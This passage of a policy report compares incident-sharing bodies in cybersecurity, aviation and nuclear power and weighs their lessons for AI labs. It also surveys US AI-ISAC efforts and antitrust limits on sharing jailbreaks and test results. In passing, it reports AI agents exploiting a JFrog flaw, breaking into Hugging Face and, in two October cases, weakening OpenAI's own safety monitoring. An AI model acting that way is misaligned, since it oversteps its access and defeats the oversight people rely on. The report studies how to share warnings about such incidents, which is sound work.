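The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that participation in the programme had grown in 2019 and 2020 but that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information. Some of it was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to a passage quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. A participant could therefore have received millions of items without learning how to respond to a threat.

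Nobody has a good measure of whether AIS prevents attacks. For the 2025 review, the inspector general's staff surveyed 135 participants, and ten replied, none of them federal agencies. The ten found the service useful, but participants who find it useful are more likely to reply. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, and CISA agreed to weigh that cost against the benefits.

AIS struggled even though it was free and its host competed with none of the companies that used it, so a neutral host is not enough to keep a sharing body working well. The programme also relied heavily on one contributor at a time. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has only six members and could have the same weakness, but it publishes no figures that would show whether it does.

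### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told their company, but the industry had no way to warn other airlines.

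The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. NASA took it over less than a year later as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA funds the system but NASA receives the reports, so pilots do not have to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

Pilots who report also get some protection. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, the violation was accidental, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to investigators, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

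Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They may phone the sender to clarify something. They send back the part of the form that carries the sender's name, as proof of reporting, and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. Fewer than 20% of reports go into the searchable public database.

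By the end of 2023, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to 8,841 a month in 2023. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led the FAA to correct a mismatch between two navigation charts. ASRS cannot order such changes, so it relies on airports and the FAA to make them.

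ASRS's experience weakens the FMF's argument that a channel needs a narrow scope to avoid overwhelming its members with reports. ASRS accepts almost any safety concern and employs experts to pick out the hazards that need an alert, which have averaged about 156 a year. A broad forum can work if somebody pays for the sorting. Sorting would cost more for AI, where an analyst might need to run a model to check a report, but the companies involved can afford it.

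The individual repairs are better evidence than the number of reports, because people choose whether to report. A rise may mean more hazards or only more willingness to write about them. An aviation-safety encyclopedia's article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns against using the reports as valid statistics. Accident figures don't show how much ASRS helped either. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) notes that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much. But ASRS existed for only the last 15 of those years, and Boeing and the FAA were working on safety throughout.

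### How the nuclear industry missed a warning

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the supervisor on shift, describes an event that began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, in which part of the reactor core melted. Davis-Besse escaped serious damage.

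Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. Valves of this type had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disregarded several such warnings.

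The NRC did mention Davis-Besse to other plants, in a routine monthly report. According to Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, the utility that ran Three Mile Island sued the NRC for $4 billion, arguing that it had not passed on what happened there, but the court held that listing the event in the report was enough. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background sorted such reports, which could take months to reach the people who trained the operators. The notice was accurate and reached the right company, but it contained no warning that the company's own operators might be about to make a serious mistake.

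### Secret grades and public consequences

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. It collects reports of problems from its members and posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant. Unlike FS-ISAC and ASRS, it also inspects and grades its members.

*Changing Business as Usual* describes INPO's inspections in about 2010. A team of around 20 visited each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and about a month preparing and reviewing. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant operational problems serious enough to shut it down.

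Only the utility's own leaders learned the detailed results. But once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and colleagues might offer to lend the plant some staff. At dinner that evening, INPO publicly congratulated only the sites that had earned a 1.

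The grades also affected insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, could read them at INPO's office and charged less to cover highly rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove it had equivalent oversight or risk losing its cover. No utility ever left, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that the institute had never needed to suspend a member.

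INPO's own figures show large gains. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used modelling to link INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

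These results cannot show how much INPO contributed. Every US nuclear operator has belonged since the beginning, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Regulators also tightened their requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Unexpected shutdowns lose money, so owners had reason to improve anyway. The grades might have helped outsiders separate these causes, but they are secret.

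INPO was also slow at times. In December 1984, its inspectors began to report pervasive problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the company's leaders did not lose their jobs until 1988, after the NRC had shut the plant and an INPO panel had condemned the plan to restart it. *Changing Business as Usual* treats the case as the moment when INPO proved its power, but the case also suggests that peer pressure alone was not enough for more than three years.

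Davis-Besse, where an earlier near miss had helped to show why INPO was needed, had another serious problem in March 2002. Workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years, and neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had stopped it.

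In about 2010, 80% to 90% of sites had a grade of 1 or 2, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The plants may have been very good, or the graders may have been generous. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants without enough scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

### Which features would carry over to AI?

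The industries' bodies differ from one another and from the FMF in several ways that may affect how well they work.

| | FS-ISAC | ASRS | INPO | FMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Members' own centre | NASA | Members' own institute | Members' own non-profit |
| Who pays | Members | FAA | Utilities | AI companies |
| Protection for whoever reports | Name removed | Name removed, limited immunity | Plant's name removed, grades secret | Terms unpublished |
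| What the regulator learns | Only what the sender permits | Alerts and the public database | Serious problems at particular plants | Nothing through the agreement |
| What the public sees | Little | Searchable reports without names | Little | General guidance |

ASRS has the strongest claim to being a neutral host, because the people who file reports neither own nor fund it. INPO belongs to its industry but stays out of campaigns to promote nuclear power because it believes they would damage its credibility. The oil industry shows the danger of combining safety work with advocacy. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards and also lobbied, and *Changing Business as Usual* found that its standards increasingly reflected what almost every operator could easily achieve. The institute also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped to identify risks.

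The FMF has no comparable record of resisting safety rules, but it has argued against broad mandatory reporting and asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance. Both positions may be right, but they would be more persuasive from a body that the companies did not fund. An outside host would have trouble finding staff who understand the newest models well enough to judge a report. INPO manages this by matching industry pay and borrowing employees. In AI, matching pay would be expensive, and borrowing employees would put rivals' engineers inside one another's laboratories.

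The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individuals who report, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is between companies. An engineer whose employer decides not to share information has no equivalent way to report it through the Forum. Copying the FAA's immunity would not help much, because an AI engineer usually risks losing a job rather than a licence. Removing names would also protect an engineer at one of a few leading labs less than it protects a pilot, whose report is one of more than 100,000 a year.

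INPO is backed by a regulator. If it finds serious problems at a plant, it tells the NRC, which can shut the reactor. *Changing Business as Usual* describes what happened when other industries policed themselves without that pressure. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which it ended in 2008 after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities promised to manage coal ash under a voluntary plan, but in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of it.

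From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. European regulators required companies to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. Weather and working practices may explain some of the gap, but it is large.

US regulators have no licensing system like the NRC's that would let them shut down an AI model, although the export controls on Fable 5 had much the same effect for a few weeks. The FMF takes no part in mandatory reporting and has no published duty to tell an agency about a member that ignores a warning. Members would probably share less with a forum that had this duty. INPO's compromise is to tell the company about a problem first, let the company report it, and then make sure it has done so. AI companies could accept a similar rule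 for the most serious cases without giving the government access to every exchange.

A close relationship can also weaken the regulator. In 2007 INPO wrote that it must not become, or seem to become, an extension of the NRC. The NRC's chair appeared beside an INPO executive at the institute's 2025 conference, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), and the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) names both bodies as preparers. Neither fact implies wrongdoing, but Camacho reports that the NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If a forum's success becomes a reason to inspect less, the public has to rely on grades it cannot see.

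Nuclear utilities insure one another through a company they own, so an accident at one plant costs them all. They also fear that a single accident would turn the public against every reactor. AI developers have a similar but weaker fear, and they have no mutual insurer. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, its rivals could keep selling theirs and might have gained customers.

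Safety also saves utilities money directly. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI company may save much less by fixing an obscure flaw, and a stricter safeguard may annoy paying customers.

Utilities now compete in some markets, but members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) have kept sharing information. They leave out cost and marketing data and promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. They also give away little by helping a rival run its reactor, because electricity is the same whichever plant it comes from. But an AI laboratory that explains how it made its model refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones may give up an advantage that attracts customers.

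INPO's two-year inspection cycle would be too slow for grading individual AI models, which companies replace within months. Inspectors could grade practices that change more slowly, such as how a company tests its models, who can stop a release, and how quickly it acts on warnings. A poor grade, shared in a private meeting, might embarrass an AI company's chief executive as much as a 4 embarrasses the head of a utility. Urgent warnings would need a system more like FS-ISAC's alerts.

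It is not yet clear whether the nuclear industry's model can attract companies that resemble AI start-ups. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Camacho found that only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers, though several others said they might take part later. Aalo Atomics' adviser thought it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small reactors. The consultant Scott Morris said newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not experienced its benefits. INPO has set up an advisory committee to give newcomers influence over its methods. Its executives expect more of them to join as their reactors get closer to operating and insurers start asking how they are run.

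## How far has the United States got in building a sharing centre for AI?

The US government proposed an ISAC for AI in July 2025, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that one had opened. Several other federal channels exist, but they accept different kinds of information from different people, and none clearly covers an AI system that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

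### The official AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave the job of building the centre to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The centre was to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors such as banking and energy. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

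A separate private body launched in October 2025 under the same name as the centre in the Action Plan, so "the AI-ISAC" can refer to either.

On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, gave the fullest public account of the federal project. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him describing a "pre-decisional memo" that was still circulating among agencies, with several options open and no timeline. Officials had not yet decided how far government or industry should lead. They wanted to avoid duplicating what companies had already built, and to get the design right so that industry would not later set up "a separate, parallel group", though the private AI-ISAC was by then about four months old.

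No public document shows that officials approved the memo. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a clearinghouse for software flaws and did not mention an AI-ISAC. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the force, although CISA's staff had been working on the AI-ISAC.

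The task force has since taken up some of the same questions. On 12 November it discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to a Reuters story relayed in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 7 December the administration told regulators to review their policies and encourage companies to share more cybersecurity information voluntarily, both with government and with one another (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies seldom publish drafts, so work on the AI-ISAC may still be under way. But sixteen months after the Action Plan, developers still could not send warnings to it.

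### Three channels that do exist

The oldest channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies and foreign partners. In January 2025, CISA issued a voluntary playbook for sharing information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems (CISA, 2025). It explains which protections cover the information, how partners should send it and what CISA will do with it.

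A voluntary process like this depends on the people who receive the information. An industry source told Axios that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat intelligence to (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). The source added that the remaining staff, many of them experienced, now seemed to have less freedom to work with industry.

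Companies' agreements with CAISI deal mainly with the models themselves. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, allowing government researchers to test models before and after release. In April 2026 an Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on what its Mythos model could do, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that CISA had no access to Mythos then, although the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it. CISA, which warns hospitals and power companies about hackers, therefore had to rely on what others told it about the model.

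The June order would add a second testing arrangement, in which the NSA's director decides, drawing on classified tests, which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share these assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". One company could then learn about a dangerous ability that officials found in another's model, but the order does not require such sharing, and its confidentiality terms would discourage it. The order also rules out any compulsory licence or government approval before a release.

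The third channel is the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which the administration announced on 14 July. The White House (2026) described it as a joint effort of the Treasury, DHS and the Department of War, with industry partners. It exists because AI models now find software flaws faster than people can check and fix them.

Anyone can report a software flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws matter most and help fix them. The clearinghouse then passes the fixes to software makers and infrastructure operators. In July the administrators were still working out how to share the flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber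 vulnerabilities*.

The government has not named the companies taking part. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would join, and that two similar private programmes, Akrites and Athena, already involved AI companies.

### What critics expect of Gold Eagle

Several specialists doubted that the clearinghouse would achieve much. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well. Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, said the government can only coordinate the researchers who take part, while everyone else will keep scanning what they like.

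Moussouris's more worrying objection was that the team at Carnegie Mellon that handles the reports did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. In March the security company Mandiant had found that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before patches arrived. A wait of several weeks would make that gap much longer. The database of unpatched flaws would also attract spies and criminals.

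Moussouris and others still thought Gold Eagle could be useful for checking reports before they reach the volunteers who maintain free software, many of whom are overwhelmed, and for making sure a fix gets to everyone affected. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the government was well placed to tell operators about a flaw and what to do about it. Moussouris said the government should record a baseline now and publish its successes, to find out whether any of this works. This is sensible advice, because CISA's older indicator-sharing programme ran for years without a good measure of whether it prevented attacks.

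### What each channel leaves out

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can contribute | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC playbook | Cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | JCDC partners | CISA, which may share it with partners |
| CAISI agreements | Models for testing, and briefings on them | Developers that sign | CAISI |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, especially those AI finds | Anyone | Agencies, software makers and infrastructure operators |

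OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show these gaps in practice. Gold Eagle is meant for flaws like the one OpenAI's agents exploited in JFrog's Artifactory, but OpenAI discovered the damage nine days before Gold Eagle launched and told JFrog directly. The break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen outside Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle does not replace existing channels for reporting active incidents and that companies should keep using them. The JCDC playbook would have covered the break-in, at least once somebody knew that an AI agent was responsible.

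No channel clearly covers the two October cases, in which agents weakened OpenAI's own safety monitoring, because nobody attacked OpenAI and no outside software needed a patch. OpenAI could have described the behaviour to CAISI, but other developers, who might have seen the same thing in their own agents, would not necessarily have heard about it. A jailbreak such as the one Amazon found in Fable 5 also fits poorly. It could count as a vulnerability in an AI system under the playbook, but the notice would go first to CISA, which cannot fix the model.

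Gold Eagle also depends on a law that Congress keeps renewing for short periods. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats, and a senior White House official told reporters in July that without it the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". In February, Congress had extended the Act only until the end of September. It was still in force in early November. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure operators' associations asked at that time for ten more years, citing AI threats. In December the Act was again at risk of expiring. Companies have reason to hesitate before spending a year building a sharing process if the protection might lapse halfway through.

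### ANCHOR-CI and the protections that disappeared

Companies that run critical infrastructure also lost their main forum for talking to the government, and many of them trust the version that replaced it less. They had met officials under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) since 2006, but the Trump administration ended it in March 2025 with little explanation. Industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government.

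On 1 July 2026, DHS published a notice establishing the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). According to Smart Cities Dive, its councils can cover single sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that span several sectors, or regions. CISA approves the members. The arrangement lasts two years at a time, and DHS can renew it without limit.

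ANCHOR-CI is a closed-door forum. DHS exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires public notice and open meetings when outsiders advise the government. AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, reports that CISA must still post an agenda for each meeting. CIPAC's meetings had the same exemption, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents it as a break with CIPAC. Neither exemption shields documents from freedom of information requests, as a former CISA official explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

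The loss of legal protection upset industry. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, CIPAC protected participants from liability, which let executives discuss incidents in a group without fear of regulators or antitrust cases. The new notice omits this protection. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said companies had relied on it when they talked frankly about weaknesses. WaterISAC's Jennifer Lyn Walker was also worried about the two-year terms.

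It is not entirely clear how strong the old protection was. The former CISA official, describing CIPAC's legal effects, listed private meetings, quick scheduling and freedom to choose members, but did not mention liability. Some of what companies lost may have been confidence rather than a defence they could have used in court. That would still matter, because lawyers who are unsure of the legal position usually tell executives to say less.

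AI developers have no council of their own under ANCHOR-CI. The former official suggested that CISA could set up a cross-sector council on AI threats, and developers might also fit the category for industries that span several sectors. Either kind of council could start sooner than a new ISAC, but members might share little about their failures without the legal protection.

### A new body or the existing ones?

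IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing centre, objects that an AI-ISAC would duplicate the work of existing centres. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at DHS, made the same complaint about Gold Eagle, saying it was unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could have given existing bodies more money. Each extra channel also makes it harder to work out where to send an urgent warning. Lorenc expects a "flowchart about who you tell in what order".

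The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) goes further and objects to state-run clearinghouses in general. It argues that they let officials see more of companies' private algorithms and model weights, and make it easier for companies to capture their regulators. It argues instead for voluntary disclosure under common norms and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which worked without a government intermediary. Glasswing is a good example of one company helping others find flaws in ordinary software, but it is much weaker evidence that rival developers would tell one another about flaws in their own models.

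The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a different reason to be wary of a large new institution, since its argument for keeping its own channel narrow is also an argument against an AI-ISAC that serves every infrastructure sector. But the FMF's channel excludes the government, so it cannot do the job the Action Plan described.

The strongest argument for a new body is that a single AI flaw can affect many industries. If someone finds a way to make a popular model leak its users' data, banks, hospitals and utilities could all be exposed at once, and only the developer can fix the model. Existing ISACs can warn their own members but have no special access to the developer. A small AI centre that sent alerts through the existing ISACs would fill that gap without building a second network. It would need staff who understand the models, which none of the current plans provides for.

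### Who should belong, and what should they report?

The paper *AI Integrity* proposed putting developers, data centre operators and national security agencies in a single body. Americans for Responsible Innovation defined the sector about as broadly in an August 2026 report, which asked the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. The report counted models, data centres and specialised hardware as parts of the sector, and argued that AI is so closely tied to public services and other critical sectors that one attack could spread through many industries (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). The designation would bring federal money and services, and the report wanted CISA to lead (Johnson, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, 2026).

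A wide membership suits warnings about attacks on buildings and networks. A data centre operator needs to know about a hacker who is targeting cooling systems, and a developer loses little by passing that on. Wide membership works much less well for embarrassing news about models, because a developer may not want to describe a failure in front of an agency that could restrict its products. FS-ISAC, the banks' centre, avoids a similar problem by keeping supervisors out of its members' channels. A forum could discuss flaws in models within a small inner group and send finished alerts to a much wider list.

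Officials might also ask for something in return for government membership. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups have lobbied for critical infrastructure status and for more freedom to exchange information about US citizens with federal law enforcement. Rules limiting an AI centre to technical information would make it harder to use for sharing information about citizens. They would reduce safety very little, because other developers do not need information about people who protest at data centres.

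The choice of lead agency also affects trust. Moussouris thought that the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships to run Gold Eagle, whereas researchers had built decades of trust with the Carnegie Mellon team and had working relationships with CISA. The administration had reason to choose the Treasury, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos, and CISA has lost many of its staff.

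The last disagreement is over which risks the centre should cover. The Action Plan called for sharing information on AI *security* threats, which would include a criminal who uses a model to write malware but not necessarily an agent that breaks rules on its own. A centre limited to security could start sooner, and security teams already have formats for exchanging technical traces of attacks. The 2015 Act was also written for cyber threats, so reports of an accident without an attacker might not have the same legal protection.

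The events of 2026 are a strong argument for including accidents and misbehaviour in the centre's remit. The most serious incidents came from models being tested or used in a company's own systems, and the useful lesson for other developers was how the company had set up its sandbox, graders or monitoring. A remit as broad as that of aviation's reporting system is workable if someone pays experts to sort the reports. In an expert agenda of July 2026, incident sharing ranked second in importance but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are judgements rather than results, but the gap is what one would expect if sharing is valuable and the staff who make it useful are expensive.

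### Britain and the European Union

Britain's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models by agreement with their developers. It has more public standing than CAISI, but it also relies on companies' cooperation, and testing models is a different task from passing warnings between companies.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include malfunctions as well as attacks if they cause enough harm, so the requirement covers accidents that the American channels leave out. Most harmless near misses don't have to be reported, and developers must inform the AI Office, not their rivals. A European developer that wants to warn its competitors about a flaw still needs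 a voluntary channel.

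## What may competitors lawfully share about AI risks?

Any voluntary channel between rival developers has to comply with antitrust law. American and European law both allow competitors to warn one another about dangers but forbid cooperation that weakens competition. A conversation about safety can become such cooperation if it reveals what a company will sell, when, or to whom.

### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

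Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. Whoever sues must first prove that an agreement exists. A company that decides alone to hold back a model does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. But an agreement does not have to be written down, and courts can infer one from what companies tell each other and do afterwards.

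The per se rule usually covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and good intentions are no defence, according to Nicholas Felstead's survey of the law, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a defined market. The companies must then show that it also helps competition, for example by improving their products. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step. In a 2021 ruling on college sports, the Supreme Court cited a count in which they had done so in 809 of 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977.

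A company that does lose an antitrust case can pay heavily, and many parties can bring one. The Justice Department can prosecute crimes under the Sherman Act. The states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, can bring civil cases. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses, and no federal agency can block their suits.

### When the information itself is the problem

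A court may treat an exchange of information as evidence of a secret deal on prices, or find that the exchange itself was an unlawful agreement. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told one another, on request, the latest price they had charged a particular customer. Relatively few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were much alike, and the exchange kept prices stable. In a 1978 case about plasterboard, the Court explained that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, because they sometimes make a market work better. Judges have to consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

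In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York allowed a lawsuit to proceed against oil companies that had shared data on what they paid professional staff. The court considered how current and specific the data was and whether the public could see it, so old, averaged and published figures are the safest to share.

Only a few companies build leading AI models, which makes a court more suspicious of the information they exchange. But their models differ and change every few months, so fixing prices would be harder than it was for box makers. Felstead's survey lists future prices, product strategies and data about particular customers as sensitive. For AI labs, projected release dates would also be sensitive.

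### The European Union's stricter rule on meetings

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Companies engage in a concerted practice when they knowingly cooperate in a way that makes each less uncertain about what the others will do, even if they agree on nothing. In June 2001 five Dutch mobile phone operators met once and discussed cutting the payments dealers received for signing up subscribers. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held in their case that a single meeting can be enough. The court also presumes that a company that stays in the market uses what it heard, unless the company proves otherwise.

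Under this rule, if an executive mentions a planned price rise at a workshop, rivals who hear it and say nothing may be liable too. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors advise those rivals to object clearly or report the matter to the authorities. The Chatham House Rule makes this awkward, because a guest who needs to prove they objected may have to reveal who was speaking. EU competition law would still apply to an American lab at a meeting in California if the exchange affected competition in Europe.

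Article 101 restricts competitors from sharing information that helps them predict one another's behaviour in the market. Details of a jailbreak seldom do that. Article 101 also permits cooperation that brings technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the companies restrict competition no more than they need to, and enough competition remains. The companies have to prove all of this.

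### Sending a rival a jailbreak

Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that defeats its model's safeguards against weapons research and sends it to OpenAI. A single unprompted notice is hardly an agreement, but the Frontier Model Forum's members have signed one, so a court would probably look at the effects of their exchanges under the rule of reason. It would ask what OpenAI had learned about Anthropic's business and whether customers had lost anything. OpenAI would have learned that a safeguard failed but nothing about prices or plans, and both companies could make their models safer. A plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition.

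The answer could change if the notice also said that the repair would arrive with a new model in March, because a release date is commercially sensitive. It could also change if the companies agreed how to respond. Forum members have jointly developed guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts. If each company can depart from the guidance, a court would probably treat it like an ordinary safety standard. But if all the companies promised to refuse the same questions, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell, and a biologist who could no longer get useful answers anywhere might have a legal complaint.

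Excluding companies also carries some legal risk. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose rules let members keep their local competitors from joining. Courts today are more tolerant of selective membership unless the group controls something rivals need to compete. A developer such as xAI can look for jailbreaks itself, so a claim against the Forum would probably fail, but it would be stronger if customers or insurers began to require membership.

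### Exchanging unreleased test results

Suppose two labs swap scores from tests of whether their unreleased models could help someone make a pathogen. The swap has an obvious safety purpose, but a high score also shows how capable a rival's next model is and perhaps how soon it will appear. A court would ask the same questions as in the oil companies' case, and the answers would count against the labs because the results are current, specific and secret.

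The court would also ask how the labs behaved afterwards. A lab that learns its rival is six months behind may take longer to release its own model or charge more for it. The extra time might make the model safer, but antitrust law is meant to keep labs under pressure to release better products quickly.

The labs can lower the legal risk by changing what they exchange, who sees it, or when. They could share a test and the score that should cause concern, then each run the test privately. They could send results to an independent body that warns members about a danger without naming the model. They could limit access to safety staff who have no say in pricing or launches, or wait until both models are on sale. Waiting is the safest option legally, but any warning would arrive after customers had started using the models.

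OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. The labs may equally have wanted to hide unreleased models from their closest competitor.

### Naming suspicious accounts so that others can block them

Developers that suspect someone of copying their models at scale could warn one another about the accounts involved. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks they could usefully share information such as account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashed prompts are scrambled versions that let companies find matches without reading the originals.

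The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1925. Cement makers had promised building contractors a fixed price for the cement a particular job required. Some contractors signed up with several makers for the same job and, when prices rose, took far more than they needed. The makers' association investigated and told its members which contractors were doing this. The Court found no violation, because the makers were protecting themselves against fraud and had not agreed on what to do about it.

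A court would therefore ask whether each lab made its own decision to block an account. A lab that receives a warning, checks its own records and closes the account is in much the same position as the cement makers. If the labs agree to ban any customer that one of them bans, they risk being accused of a boycott, which courts sometimes condemn per se. That accusation would be much more convincing from an American start-up that built a competing product and lost access to every leading model at once than from someone who had opened thousands of accounts under false names.

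The warning's other contents also matter. A lab does not need to tell its rivals how much the customer spent or what discount it received. The difference between recognising an attacker and jointly shutting one out helps to explain the Forum's caution over distillation.

### Agreeing to delay a release

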